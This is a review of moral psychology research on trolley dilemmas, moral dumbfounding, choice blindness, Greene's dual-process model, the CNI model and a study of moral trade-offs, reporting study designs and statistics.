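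Railton tested this idea with new trolley cases. In Wave, a bystander can wave five workers off the track, but a sixth worker will see the gesture, step onto the track and die. In Beckon, the bystander can beckon to a large man, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Neither case involves force, and in both one person dies and five live. Yet 87% of Railton's students approved of waving and only 42% approved of beckoning. In addition, 79% said they would have less trust in a roommate who had beckoned, while 68% said their trust in one who had waved would not change. Railton's explanation was that people judge the agent as well as the act, and that someone who beckons a man to his death betrays the man's trust.

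The students were taking his introductory ethics class, and no case had more than 45 respondents. McHugh and colleagues also noticed that the two cases differ in more than the gesture, since the death is a side effect in Wave and a means in Beckon. They therefore wrote two further versions, one in which waving brings a man onto the track to stop the trolley, and one in which beckoning to the five workers causes a death as a side effect. In their first study, 305 people at the University of Limerick judged all four cases.

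Approval depended very strongly on whether the death was a means, and the gesture made no detectable difference. Judging by the paper's regression results, about nine in ten participants approved when the death was a side effect, and about a third approved when it was a means. Trust followed the same pattern, so there is no sign that participants found beckoning treacherous in itself.

McHugh and colleagues took this as support for the distinction between means and side effects, but their new versions also have a confound. In both side-effect versions the bystander gestures to the five workers and saves them, while in both means versions he gestures to the man who will die. Gesturing to the man is a victim intervention, so Waldmann and his colleagues would also predict that people object to it. This may be why the difference is so much larger than in the looping-track cases, where the agent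 always acts on the trolley. McHugh and colleagues add that some readers may not believe a man's body could stop a trolley.

Their second study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. It had 2,213 participants from Ireland, Britain and the United States. The stories, about a trolley, a car, a bus and an escalator, varied both personal force and whether the death was a means. The table gives approval rates calculated from the regression.

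| | Death is a side effect | Death is a means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 79% | 55% |
| Personal force | 67% | 47% |

Using someone as a means lowered approval about twice as much as using force did. The two factors together lowered approval slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, unlike in Greene and colleagues' footbridge experiments, though the evidence for any interaction was weak. These figures only roughly measure each factor's effect, because the bus story always involved a push and the car story never did.

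The bus story supports Railton most. A suicide bomber is running towards the closing doors of a bus, and a passenger can save the five people on board by pushing a large man into him. The push uses force and uses the man as a means, yet 55.9% of participants approved. Most rejected pushing someone down an escalator to block a bomber, which also uses force and uses a person as a means. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people are used to being jostled at bus doors, so a push there may seem less shocking. Learned expectations would explain this difference well, unlike a rule that mentions only force and means.

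McHugh and colleagues point out that the results fit Railton's account but also fit theories on which people sort acts into categories, or find it more upsetting to harm someone as a means to an end. They add that his general account would have been consistent with the first study whether or not the gesture mattered. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's expectations first and use them to predict verdicts on new cases. The trust ratings in the second study did predict whether people approved of an act, but participants gave them after making their choice, so they may have trusted the agent because they already approved of what he did.

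## Whether people can explain their verdicts

Haidt and Mikhail both expect people to have trouble explaining their moral verdicts, Haidt because he thinks people come up with reasons after reaching the verdict, and Mikhail because he thinks the rules are tacit. Poor justifications therefore count against the view that people consciously apply principles, but they don't help us decide between Haidt and Mikhail. It is also hard to tell whether someone has no reason or has just failed to give one that the interviewer will accept.

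### The dumbfounding interviews

Moral dumbfounding means holding to a moral verdict while admitting to having no reason for it. For many years, almost all the evidence for it came from one small study. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed roughly 30 University of Virginia undergraduates about five situations.

Two of the stories were meant to provoke quick condemnation while removing the usual grounds for it. In one, Julie and Mark, the brother and sister, sleep together on holiday. In the other, Jennifer, a vegetarian who works in a pathology lab, takes home a piece of a donated human body, cooks it and eats it. A third story, included for comparison, was a dilemma from Kohlberg's research in which a man called Heinz steals a drug to save his dying wife. The last two situations were not moral ones. The interviewer invited students to drink juice into which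 he had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and offered them two dollars to sign a paper that sold him their soul but stated that it was not a binding contract.

In each case the interviewer asked for a verdict or a decision and then argued against it. If a student condemned Julie and Mark, the interviewer replied that nobody had come to harm and that being disgusting does not make an act wrong. The share of students who said the act was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, so about two-thirds still condemned it. During that discussion, 23 students said they thought the act was wrong but could not explain why. Eleven said so about Jennifer, and only two about Heinz.

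The interviewer also argued with students about Heinz, so being challenged is not enough to leave people without an answer. But the Heinz story gives students a reason on each side, the life at stake and the theft, while in the stories about Julie and Mark and about Jennifer, students have to find their own reasons.

In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". He said that some students had been flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly insisted that it was just wrong.

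The study was never peer reviewed. In the doctoral thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, McHugh (2018) points out that the study also did not define a measure of dumbfounding or report how many students were dumbfounded. The researchers counted admissions of having no reason and remarks such as "It's just wrong", but did not specify whether either was enough to classify a student as dumbfounded. Later researchers had to choose their own criteria, and their estimates range from almost nobody to about a third of participants.

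### Whether people believed the story

Unless the students accepted that Julie and Mark came to no harm, the interviews don't show that people keep their verdicts after their reasons fail. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the students had accepted this. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

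The researchers then held interviews like the original ones with 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the act. These students could choose reasons from a list of five harms, add their own, or say that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer reminded them of the precautions in the story and told them it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of listed harms that students cited fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Of the 21, 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason.

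Most of them therefore counted as dumbfounded by the original criteria. Yet at the end of the interview, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of those he asked said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody had been harmed.

This is strong evidence that such an interview can make people who have reasons look as if they have none, but weaker evidence that those reasons produced the verdict. If dyadic completion occurs, condemning Julie and Mark could have led students to expect harm. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that someone who expects harm has a reason to disapprove, wherever the expectation came from. That is a good reply to the claim that people lack reasons, but it does not answer Haidt's claim that the verdict comes before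 the reasons.

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues asked 53 students for a verdict on Julie and Mark. Four weeks later they asked the students whether they believed that nobody was harmed, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Just 14 students both believed that nobody was harmed and thought harmless violations acceptable, so only these 14 had no reason to object. Four of them had nevertheless condemned the act, and the researchers interviewed them. One withdrew her verdict, one decided that harmless violations could be wrong after all, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict and could not resolve the inconsistency. The researchers therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, or about 2%.

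That figure is too low to be a fair estimate, because 39 of the 53 students had a reason to object and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. The verdicts are more informative. Of the 14 students with no reason to object, 29% condemned the act, compared with about 82% of the others. Disgust also predicted condemnation, but not significantly once the researchers controlled for whether a student expected the relationship to suffer. The sample is small, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that disgust determines the verdict regardless of what people believe about harm.

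### The risk of harm

Someone who accepts that nobody was harmed can still object that somebody might have been. A drunk driver who gets home safely has hurt nobody, but most people condemn him anyway. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (2019) that people may see Julie and Mark the same way. If so, telling people that no harm occurred does not answer their objection.

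The researchers asked 238 people online about Jennifer, and about a milder version of the Julie and Mark story that makes them first cousins. People who saw a greater chance that the act could have had harmful consequences judged it more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer. In two further experiments, participants also reported their feelings. Across the six stories in those experiments, wrongness correlated between 0.54 and 0.63 with perceived risk and between 0.49 and 0.80 with disgust. Disgust was the better predictor in five of the six, so the correlations do not favour risk as the explanation.

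A final experiment varied how much people thought about risk. Some of the 636 participants read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read three neutral ways events could have gone differently, such as the cousins visiting Switzerland instead of France. Reading about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for Jennifer, on a seven-point scale. These effects are small, and most of the condemnation was present without the prompt. Participants may have thought of the risks unprompted, but the experiment cannot show whether they did.

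Still, people's verdicts on taboo acts do respond to a relevant reason. Stanley and colleagues add that people find it hard to talk about incest at all and may never have put their objections into words. Their failure to give a reason on the spot is therefore poor evidence that they don't have one.

### Counting dumbfounded people

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, tried to settle on a measure of dumbfounding. In interviews about four stories, the rate of admitting to having no reason was 17%, and the rate of unsupported declarations such as "It's just wrong" was 9%. In a later computer version, participants read counterarguments and were then asked how there could be anything wrong with an act that harmed nobody. They could answer that there was nothing wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but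 they could not think of a reason. In a college sample, 20% chose the last answer, as did 16% of an online sample. Counting unsupported declarations in the written answers as well raises the rates to 32% and 24%.

It is doubtful whether such declarations should count. Royzman and colleagues argue that someone who answers "Incest is wrong" has stated a rule from which the verdict on Julie and Mark follows. In their last study, students who gave answers like this were more likely to say that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody.

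McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, made a different objection to the estimate of one in 53, which is that agreeing with a reason does not show that it produced the verdict. Someone who turns down a swim because it is too much effort may agree when a friend adds that the beach will be crowded, even though the crowd played no part in the decision. The researchers therefore ran three studies in which they excluded people only if they had both endorsed a principle about harm or norms and mentioned it when explaining their verdict in their own words. The table shows how many participants condemned the act but chose "can't think of a reason".

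| Participants | All participants | Leaving out anyone who endorsed a principle | Leaving out only those who endorsed and mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| 111 | 21 (19%) | 2 of 20 | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| 502 | 88 (18%) | 9 of 84 | 52 of 294 (18%) |

Of the 183 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, 98 had endorsed a principle that supposedly gave them a reason to condemn it. Endorsing a principle when a researcher offers it is evidently a poor guide to what produced a verdict. Even excluding everyone who endorsed one did not eliminate dumbfounding, since 11 of the remaining 118 people (9%) still chose "can't think of a reason".

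Participants who chose "can't think of a reason" could condemn the act without writing anything, so some may have chosen it to save effort. In two of the studies, researchers also tested whether people apply the harm principle consistently, by asking whether boxing and contact sports are wrong. In the smaller study, only one person was consistent. But this test is too strict, because someone can accept the risk of a broken nose in boxing and still object to the risk of wrecking a family. The studies suggest that the phenomenon is real, and that roughly a tenth to a fifth of people admit to having no reason when pressed about Julie and Mark. That is a much smaller share than the two-thirds who went on condemning the act in the original interviews.

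One explanation for dumbfounding is that people learn that taboo acts are wrong from how others treat them, and seldom hear anyone discuss why. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Scottish parliamentary committee that took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without debating the arguments. On this account, people could be just as dumbfounded about non-moral classifications they learned without discussion.

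Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that a distracting task made dumbfounding more common but left verdicts unchanged, as Haidt's model predicts. McHugh's thesis includes seven experiments designed to raise or lower the rate of dumbfounding, four of them using distracting tasks. The experiments produced only weak evidence for the explanations they tested.

### Which principles people can state

In a dumbfounding interview, researchers ask people why an act is wrong. Cushman and colleagues asked instead whether people know which features of a case their verdicts depend on. They point out that people need only a simple principle to condemn Julie and Mark, that a brother and sister should not have sex, and can easily state it. An interviewer who asks why this is so is asking them to defend the principle. People might find it just as hard to explain why a harmful action is worse than a harmful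 omission, although most know that they think it is.

Participants first rated the 18 matched pairs of stories, including the boxcar cases. Six of the pairs compared an action with an omission. In one, Evan pulls a lever to drop a man in front of the boxcar, while Jeff refrains from pulling a lever that would stop the man from falling. The researchers then showed participants up to five of the pairs again, with the two stories side by side, reminded them which act they had judged more permissible, and asked them to justify the difference. They asked only about pairs that the participant had judged in the way the relevant principle predicts.

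The researchers analysed 526 justifications. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. It did not have to be the difference the researchers had in mind, but in 95% of sufficient justifications it was. The table shows the percentage of justifications with each feature. A justification could have more than one.

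| | Action or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Offered a principle that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Unsure how to justify the ratings | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Claimed a slip, or added facts to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most participants could explain why they had judged actions worse than omissions. They may have consciously reasoned from that principle, or they may have worked it out only when they saw the two stories together. As Cushman and colleagues acknowledge, their method is therefore better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at showing that it occurred.

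Most participants could also cite physical contact to explain their verdicts, but some then rejected it as a justification. One wrote that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, but that this was "hard to justify now". It would be odd to reason from a principle and reject it soon afterwards. More likely, contact influenced the ratings without any reasoning, and participants noticed its influence only when they compared the stories.

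Fewer than a third of participants could explain why they had judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, close to the figure for Switch and Footbridge in Hauser and colleagues' web study. Random variation cannot easily explain this. Someone who happened to rate one story 4 and the other 5 would have nothing to justify, but that should be about as common for contact as for means, since both shifted the ratings by almost the same amount on average, just under half a point. Yet participants gave sufficient explanations nearly twice as often for contact. The content of the stories cannot easily explain the difference either, since several of them appeared in more than one kind of comparison, and Evan's case appeared in all three.

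Some participants said they had clicked the wrong button, or had assumed the victim would not really be hurt. If these were all honest reports, they should have been equally common for every kind of comparison. Participants gave these explanations for 9% of the pairs they had judged about means and 9% of those about contact, but only 5% of those about actions and omissions. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people invented some of these explanations because they could not justify their ratings.

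People can state some of the principles that fit their verdicts, such as the one about actions and omissions. Other principles, such as the one about means and side effects, affect their verdicts although most people cannot state them. Researchers who had collected only justifications would probably have missed the distinction between means and side effects. So someone's inability to state a rule is not evidence that no rule affects their verdicts.

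People's inability to explain their verdicts is not evidence that they follow a tacit rule. Cushman and colleagues use "principle" to mean only a factor that shifts judgments, so their participants may have failed to report a tacit rule about means, a stronger aversion to planned harm, or an impression that harm used as a means is more intentional. These possibilities predict different verdicts in some cases, but they all predict that people will be unable to explain them.

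The results are also a reason not to generalise from Julie and Mark. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, notes that people have trouble justifying disgust but not anger, so stories that provoke disgust may exaggerate how common dumbfounding is. Even in Cushman and colleagues' study, only one of the three principles had a majority of inadequate answers.

### Defending views one never expressed

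People can fail to mention a factor that affected their verdict, and they can give reasons that had nothing to do with it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has secretly changed one's choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of these experiments. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces and explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, a card trick left them holding the face they had rejected. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

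*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. Participants filled in a paper survey about general moral principles and controversies in the news. The researchers then used a conjuring trick to reverse two of each participant's answers before discussing them with the participant. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of their original answer.

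Giving a good argument for a verdict therefore does not prove that the argument produced it. This applies both to the 81% of answers about actions and omissions that were sufficient and to what people say about Julie and Mark. But the experiment does not show that people have no moral opinions. Many people can see both sides of a public controversy, and someone who finds an unexpected answer on a form may trust the form. It would be more surprising if people failed to notice that their verdict on incest had been reversed.

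People also seem to keep some trace of their original opinion after their answers are changed. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) secretly changed some of the answers that people in Argentina had given to political statements. Participants were less confident about the changed answers than about the others, even when they had not noticed the change.

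*Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* used choice blindness to test a prediction from Haidt's model. Participants judged whether various acts were wrong. They later reread some of the descriptions and were shown the opposite answer as their own. Half saw the false answer while rereading, and half saw it only afterwards. If reading about an act triggers an intuition, the second group should have felt their own verdict before they saw the false one, and should have rejected it more often. The experiment found no difference between the groups, but this is only weak evidence against the model because a real difference could have been too small to detect.

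Stated principles do sometimes affect verdicts. Stanley and colleagues cite research in which people's agreement with a moral principle predicted their judgments across a range of dilemmas. They also cite contrary evidence that people appealed to whichever principle suited their politics. But in another study they mention, reminding people that they agreed with a principle led many to change their judgments, so people don't use principles only to defend verdicts they have already reached.

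## Emotion and cost-benefit reasoning as two processes

Haidt thinks private reasoning plays only a small part in most moral judgments, while Joshua Greene thinks it plays a regular part. In Greene's dual-process model, the thought of a harmful act such as pushing a man triggers an automatic emotional response against it, and a slower, more effortful process weighs costs and benefits. The emotional response is weak in Switch, so most people judge by costs and benefits, but in Footbridge it is strong and usually determines their judgment.

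Philosophers call a verdict that approves of killing one person to save five "utilitarian", and one that rejects it "deontological". Greene holds that automatic emotional responses drive deontological verdicts and controlled thinking drives utilitarian ones. This is stronger than the claim that some moral thinking is fast and some slow, because it links each process to the verdict it tends to produce. If he is right, people who are hurried or distracted should approve of fewer sacrifices, since they have less time or attention for weighing lives, and people asked to think carefully should approve of more.

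### The scans and the first load experiment

*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) reported two of the brain-scanning experiments that found more emotion-related activity during "personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge than during "impersonal" ones such as Switch. In each experiment, nine participants judged 60 dilemmas. They also took longer to call an act appropriate than inappropriate in the personal dilemmas, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

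Mikhail's objection, that most of the personal dilemmas described violent crimes, applies to these scans. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, add that the scans compared kinds of story rather than kinds of answer, so they provide no evidence that people who approve of pushing the man use different brain areas from people who reject it. The response times are weak evidence too. When Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed them in 2009, they found that the pattern depended on a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the act. Greene replied, correctly, that the two-process theory does not depend on dividing dilemmas into personal and impersonal ones, but the theory still needs other evidence.

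*Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment meant to interfere directly with the slower process. Participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of numerals and responding to every 5 (Scientific American, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*). The extra task slowed verdicts in favour of the sacrifice by about three-quarters of a second, but had no significant effect on the speed of other verdicts or on which verdicts people reached. This suggests that approving of a sacrifice takes some attention, but not that distraction stops people from approving.

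### Forty-four papers together

Many researchers have since tried to change the verdicts. Some made participants memorise patterns of dots or tired them out beforehand. Others set time limits, imposed delays, or told participants to think carefully. A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 such studies from 44 papers, with 14,003 participants in all. In the table, a positive number means that more reflection went with more approval of sacrifices, as Greene predicts.

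| Results included | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Studies with a successful check on the manipulation | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Student samples | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| European samples | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Two or more methods combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
| Work without peer review | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.14 |

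The overall effect was in the predicted direction but not quite significant (p = 0.057), and even the upper end of its interval was a small effect. Small studies with results against the theory also seemed to be missing from the literature. Filling in 17 results to correct for this lowered the average to −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. A second correction gave −0.11, though that method tends to overcorrect.

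Some subsets show a significant effect, but with so many comparisons a few would be expected by chance. Greene's model doesn't explain why the effect should appear in students or Europeans in particular. The studies that checked whether their manipulation worked matter more, because the model predicts an effect only if it did. Their average effect of 0.11 gives Greene some support, but it did not differ significantly from the other studies' average. The most common check compared response times, which can confirm that people answered faster but not that they stopped weighing lives.

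The effect was close to zero for personal dilemmas, which is the most damaging result for the model. Greene had recommended testing the theory on these dilemmas because the two processes should conflict in them. When the analysis was limited to personal dilemmas on which people disagree, the effect was 0.05, which was also not significant. The individual results varied a good deal, so reflection may well change verdicts in some dilemmas, but these experiments give little support to the model as a general account of which verdicts take effort.

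### Quick verdicts in favour of the better outcome

In several experiments, people readily approved of sacrifices when they had little chance to think. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, participants who had to answer quickly approved in 48.6% of cases, while those who had to wait approved in 45.3%. With more than 500 people in each group, the difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one Greene predicted.

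Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for a first answer under time pressure and mental load, then let them reconsider. Most people who approved of the sacrifice in their final answer had also approved in their first. Bago and De Neys proposed a hybrid model in which a dilemma triggers two intuitions at once, one against the harm and one for saving more people. In this model, the stronger intuition determines the first answer, and people are more likely to revise it if the two are close in strength. *Dual processes and moral conflict* adds evidence that people who reject a sacrifice are still intuitively sensitive to the number of lives it would save.

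Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, found an effect opposite to Greene's. They gave 102 students four dilemmas in two versions. In the trolley dilemma, for example, the student could either divert the trolley or, in the other version, stop a friend who was about to divert it. Students who had to remember a complicated pattern of dots were more willing to divert the trolley, or make the equivalent sacrifice in the other dilemmas, than students who had to remember an easy one. Load made no difference to whether they would stop the friend. Zheng and colleagues think that people normally hesitate to act because they consider their own responsibility for the death, and that load interferes with this. The sample was small, and the students said what they would do rather than what was permissible, so the result needs repeating.

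The hybrid model can explain more of these findings than Greene's, but it could also explain the opposite findings. Cognitive load may favour either verdict, depending on which intuition is stronger, so the model gives a firm prediction only if researchers measure the strength of the intuitions beforehand. Slow thinking may instead help people reach any conclusion that goes against their intuitions, such as that one should push in Footbridge, or perhaps that one should tell the truth when a small lie would do some good.

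If people can respond to the number of lives at stake within seconds, fast judgments include at least a rough comparison of outcomes in addition to an emotional alarm. The global contrast in Waldmann and Wiegmann's theory is one such comparison.

### Three reasons to refuse

In all these experiments, researchers infer how people think from their verdicts, but a single verdict can have several explanations. Someone who refuses to push the man may be following a norm against killing, may not care much about the five, or may generally prefer not to act. In 2017 Bertram Gawronski and colleagues proposed the CNI model to separate these possibilities. It measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

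The model requires four kinds of dilemma. A norm either forbids the act or calls for it, and acting has either better or worse consequences than not acting. With probability C, a person chooses whatever has the better consequences. If consequences do not determine her choice, she follows the norm with probability N. If the norm does not determine it either, she does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The table gives the resulting probability that she endorses acting.

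| | Acting has the better outcome | Acting has the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| A norm calls for acting | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

In each row, the difference between the two columns is C. Ordinary trolley cases all fall in the top left cell, and one cell is not enough to determine three unknowns. Suppose C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.5. The probability of approving the sacrifice is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 51%. If I alone rises to 0.7, approval falls to about 43%. A researcher with only trolley cases would conclude that people had become less concerned with saving lives, when they had only become more reluctant to act.

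This may have happened in some load experiments. Zheng and colleagues report that a study using the CNI model found that load affected the tendency towards inaction but not sensitivity to consequences. An older method, process dissociation, separates concern for outcomes from concern about harm by adding dilemmas in which the act would do more harm than good. The 2024 meta-analysis combined 12 studies that used this method, with 2,577 participants. The average effect of reflection on concern for outcomes was 0.11 standard deviations, which was again in the direction Greene predicts but again not significant (p = 0.079).

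Quinlan and Cohen object that researchers using either method still assume what they should test. The researcher decides in advance which answer counts as following consequences, and the equations do not allow for mistakes. If a person tries to save the most lives but misreads the story, the CNI model treats her error as a lack of sensitivity to consequences. The model also cannot represent a person who judges by what a good friend would do. The objection is a sound warning against reading C and N as two mechanisms in the brain, but they are still useful for describing what a set of verdicts depends on. The CNI model shows that verdicts vary with norms as well as outcomes, but it does not show whether a person applies a norm as a rule or simply feels bad about breaking it.

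### Values attached to actions

Emotion and reasoning may be the wrong pair to contrast. Weighing five lives against one has no effect on a person who cares about none of them, so the slow process also depends on feeling. The fast process requires some appraisal of the act, as Mikhail argued. A 2013 version of the dual-process theory therefore replaced the contrast with one from machine learning, between two ways of storing what is good and bad.

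A model-based learner has a causal model of its surroundings and chooses by working out where each action would lead and how good the result would be. A model-free learner stores only a number for each action in each kind of situation, based on how that action turned out in the past, with no record of why the number is high or low. Rats can behave in both ways. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food and has then eaten its fill will stop pressing under some conditions but continue under others, as if pressing were good in itself.

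The model-free learner adjusts its number after each experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward or punishment that followed, and α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected.

Suppose a small child has no feelings about pushing people, so Q starts at 0. Each time she pushes another child, he cries and an adult scolds her, which we can count as −10. With α at 0.5, the value of pushing falls to −5 after the first time, −7.5 after the second and −8.75 after the third. Years later she reads about Footbridge. She can predict from her causal model that pushing would mean one death instead of five, but pushing a person still has a value of −8.75. Nobody has ever scolded her for moving a railway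 lever, so its value is still 0 and Switch causes no conflict. She hasn't learned a rule that pushing is wrong or considered whether this particular push might be justified.

In fuller versions, r also includes the stored value of whatever the learner does next. If raising a fist usually comes before a blow, it acquires a negative value of its own. The theory can also explain why people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. Punishment attaches mainly to particular actions, and an omission usually doesn't involve one.

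Explaining the distinction between means and side effects requires assuming that people also attach values to steps in a plan. Someone who pushes the man, or drops him through a trapdoor, has to adopt "have this man hit by the trolley" as a subgoal. Plans with harming a person as a subgoal have usually gone badly, so the subgoal feels wrong. In Switch, the subgoal is only to divert a trolley. This explanation replaces Mikhail's two legal rules with learning and doesn't need the doctrine of double effect. It does still need something very like his act tree, because the learned value attaches to harm on the trunk and not to harm on a branch.

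### Disliking the act or the suffering

If people condemn acts because the acts themselves feel bad, those who dislike harmless imitations of violence should condemn real violence more. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman tested this in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* by asking people how much it would upset them to do things like stab a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife. They also asked about seeing someone suffer, such as a person who has stepped on broken glass. Participants then judged dilemmas in which someone harms one person to save several.

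In the first experiment, with 330 people, both kinds of dislike predicted condemnation about equally well, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.34. In the second, 93 people answered the questions two or three years after judging the dilemmas. Dislike of the acts still predicted their verdicts (0.31), but the correlation for dislike of suffering was weak and not significant (0.18). In a third experiment, with the questions hidden among many others and put to separate groups, the correlations were 0.49 for dislike of the acts and 0.15 for dislike of suffering.

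Suffering also matters, but its effect is hard to detect in these dilemmas because people suffer whichever choice the agent makes, so a strong dislike of suffering counts against both choices. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem with a story about a terminally ill man who asks to be killed. One group rated how wrong it would be to kill him by each of 23 methods, such as pills, a pillow or a gun. A second group rated how much each method would make him suffer, and a third rated how upsetting it would be to act out each one in a film. Suffering and upset each correlated at nearly 0.7 with wrongness and were almost unrelated to each other. Together they explained 79% of the variation in wrongness between methods.

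These results support the idea that people assign value to actions as well as outcomes, but they don't show that an action's value comes from past punishment. Someone might hate to act out shooting a friend because they believe that doing it for real is especially wrong. The learning theory also predicts stronger reactions to familiar methods of harm than to strange ones, and Miller and colleagues describe one experiment that fits this. Participants' blood pressure rose more when they considered harmless imitations of familiar violence, such as pulling the trigger of a fake gun, than strange equivalents, such as pulling the trigger with a string. Comparing moral verdicts in the same way, perhaps on shoving a man with one's hands and with one's backside, would better test whether those verdicts come from a rule or a learned dislike.

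Dislike of the imitations also correlated at 0.31 with verdicts on impersonal dilemmas, in which nobody uses force. Miller and colleagues suggest that people can come to dislike abstract kinds of act, such as murder, and not just movements such as stabbing. A value attached to "murder" would apply to new cases much as a rule does. The learning theory becomes harder to distinguish from a theory of tacit rules as the learned values cover more abstract kinds of act.

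### Giving each side some weight

Trolley cases force people to choose between two options with no compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, used a dilemma that allows one. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If it uses only conventional weapons, six million soldiers will die. If it bombs four million of B's civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also bomb fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Participants chose the combination of civilian and soldier deaths that felt morally right.

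The 1,745 participants judged 21 versions with different numbers of lives at stake, then judged all 21 again with a change in who had supported or volunteered for the war. In at least one of the two rounds, 71% chose compromises, killing some civilians to save some of the soldiers. They saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers, and sacrificed fewer civilians when the soldiers were volunteers.

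Greene and Cushman suggested that the emotional alarm acts as an absolute demand, which people cannot weigh against other values. On that view, people would either spare every civilian or save every soldier. A fixed learned dislike of bombing civilians also fails to explain why people compromise. If the dislike is fixed at −8.75 however many people the bombing kills, anyone willing to bomb would continue until the total number of deaths was as low as possible. People would compromise only if the dislike grew with the number of victims or each further life saved counted for less.

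Guzmán and colleagues propose that people unconsciously construct a "rightness function", which ranks every possible combination of lives, and choose the highest-ranked one available. The function they fitted to the average answers is close to

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c is the number of civilians spared, s the number of soldiers saved and α the weight given to civilians. The estimate of α was 0.61 when nobody had chosen to fight, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. With α at 0.61, the best choice in the example above is to spare about two million civilians and save about 2.9 million soldiers, or 49% of them. If each civilian death saved three soldiers instead of 1.5, the best choice would be to save 66%.

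The researchers also tested whether each person's answers were consistent with some ranking of the options. Suppose someone can save either seven million soldiers and no civilians, or three million soldiers and one million civilians, and she chooses the second. She must then also prefer that choice to saving only six million soldiers and no civilians. In another version, she chooses to save six million soldiers and no civilians when she could have saved four million soldiers and one million civilians. The option she rejected saves more soldiers than her first choice and just as many civilians, so her two answers contradict each other.

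A person could make up to 152 such violations over the 21 versions. The median was 61 for simulated people who answered at random, and 45 for simulated people who responded to the numbers as the participants did on average but drew each answer separately. In the basic version of the story, 71% of the real participants made none. Consistency is harder for people who choose compromises, but 59% of the participants who did so made none and 92% made seven or fewer.

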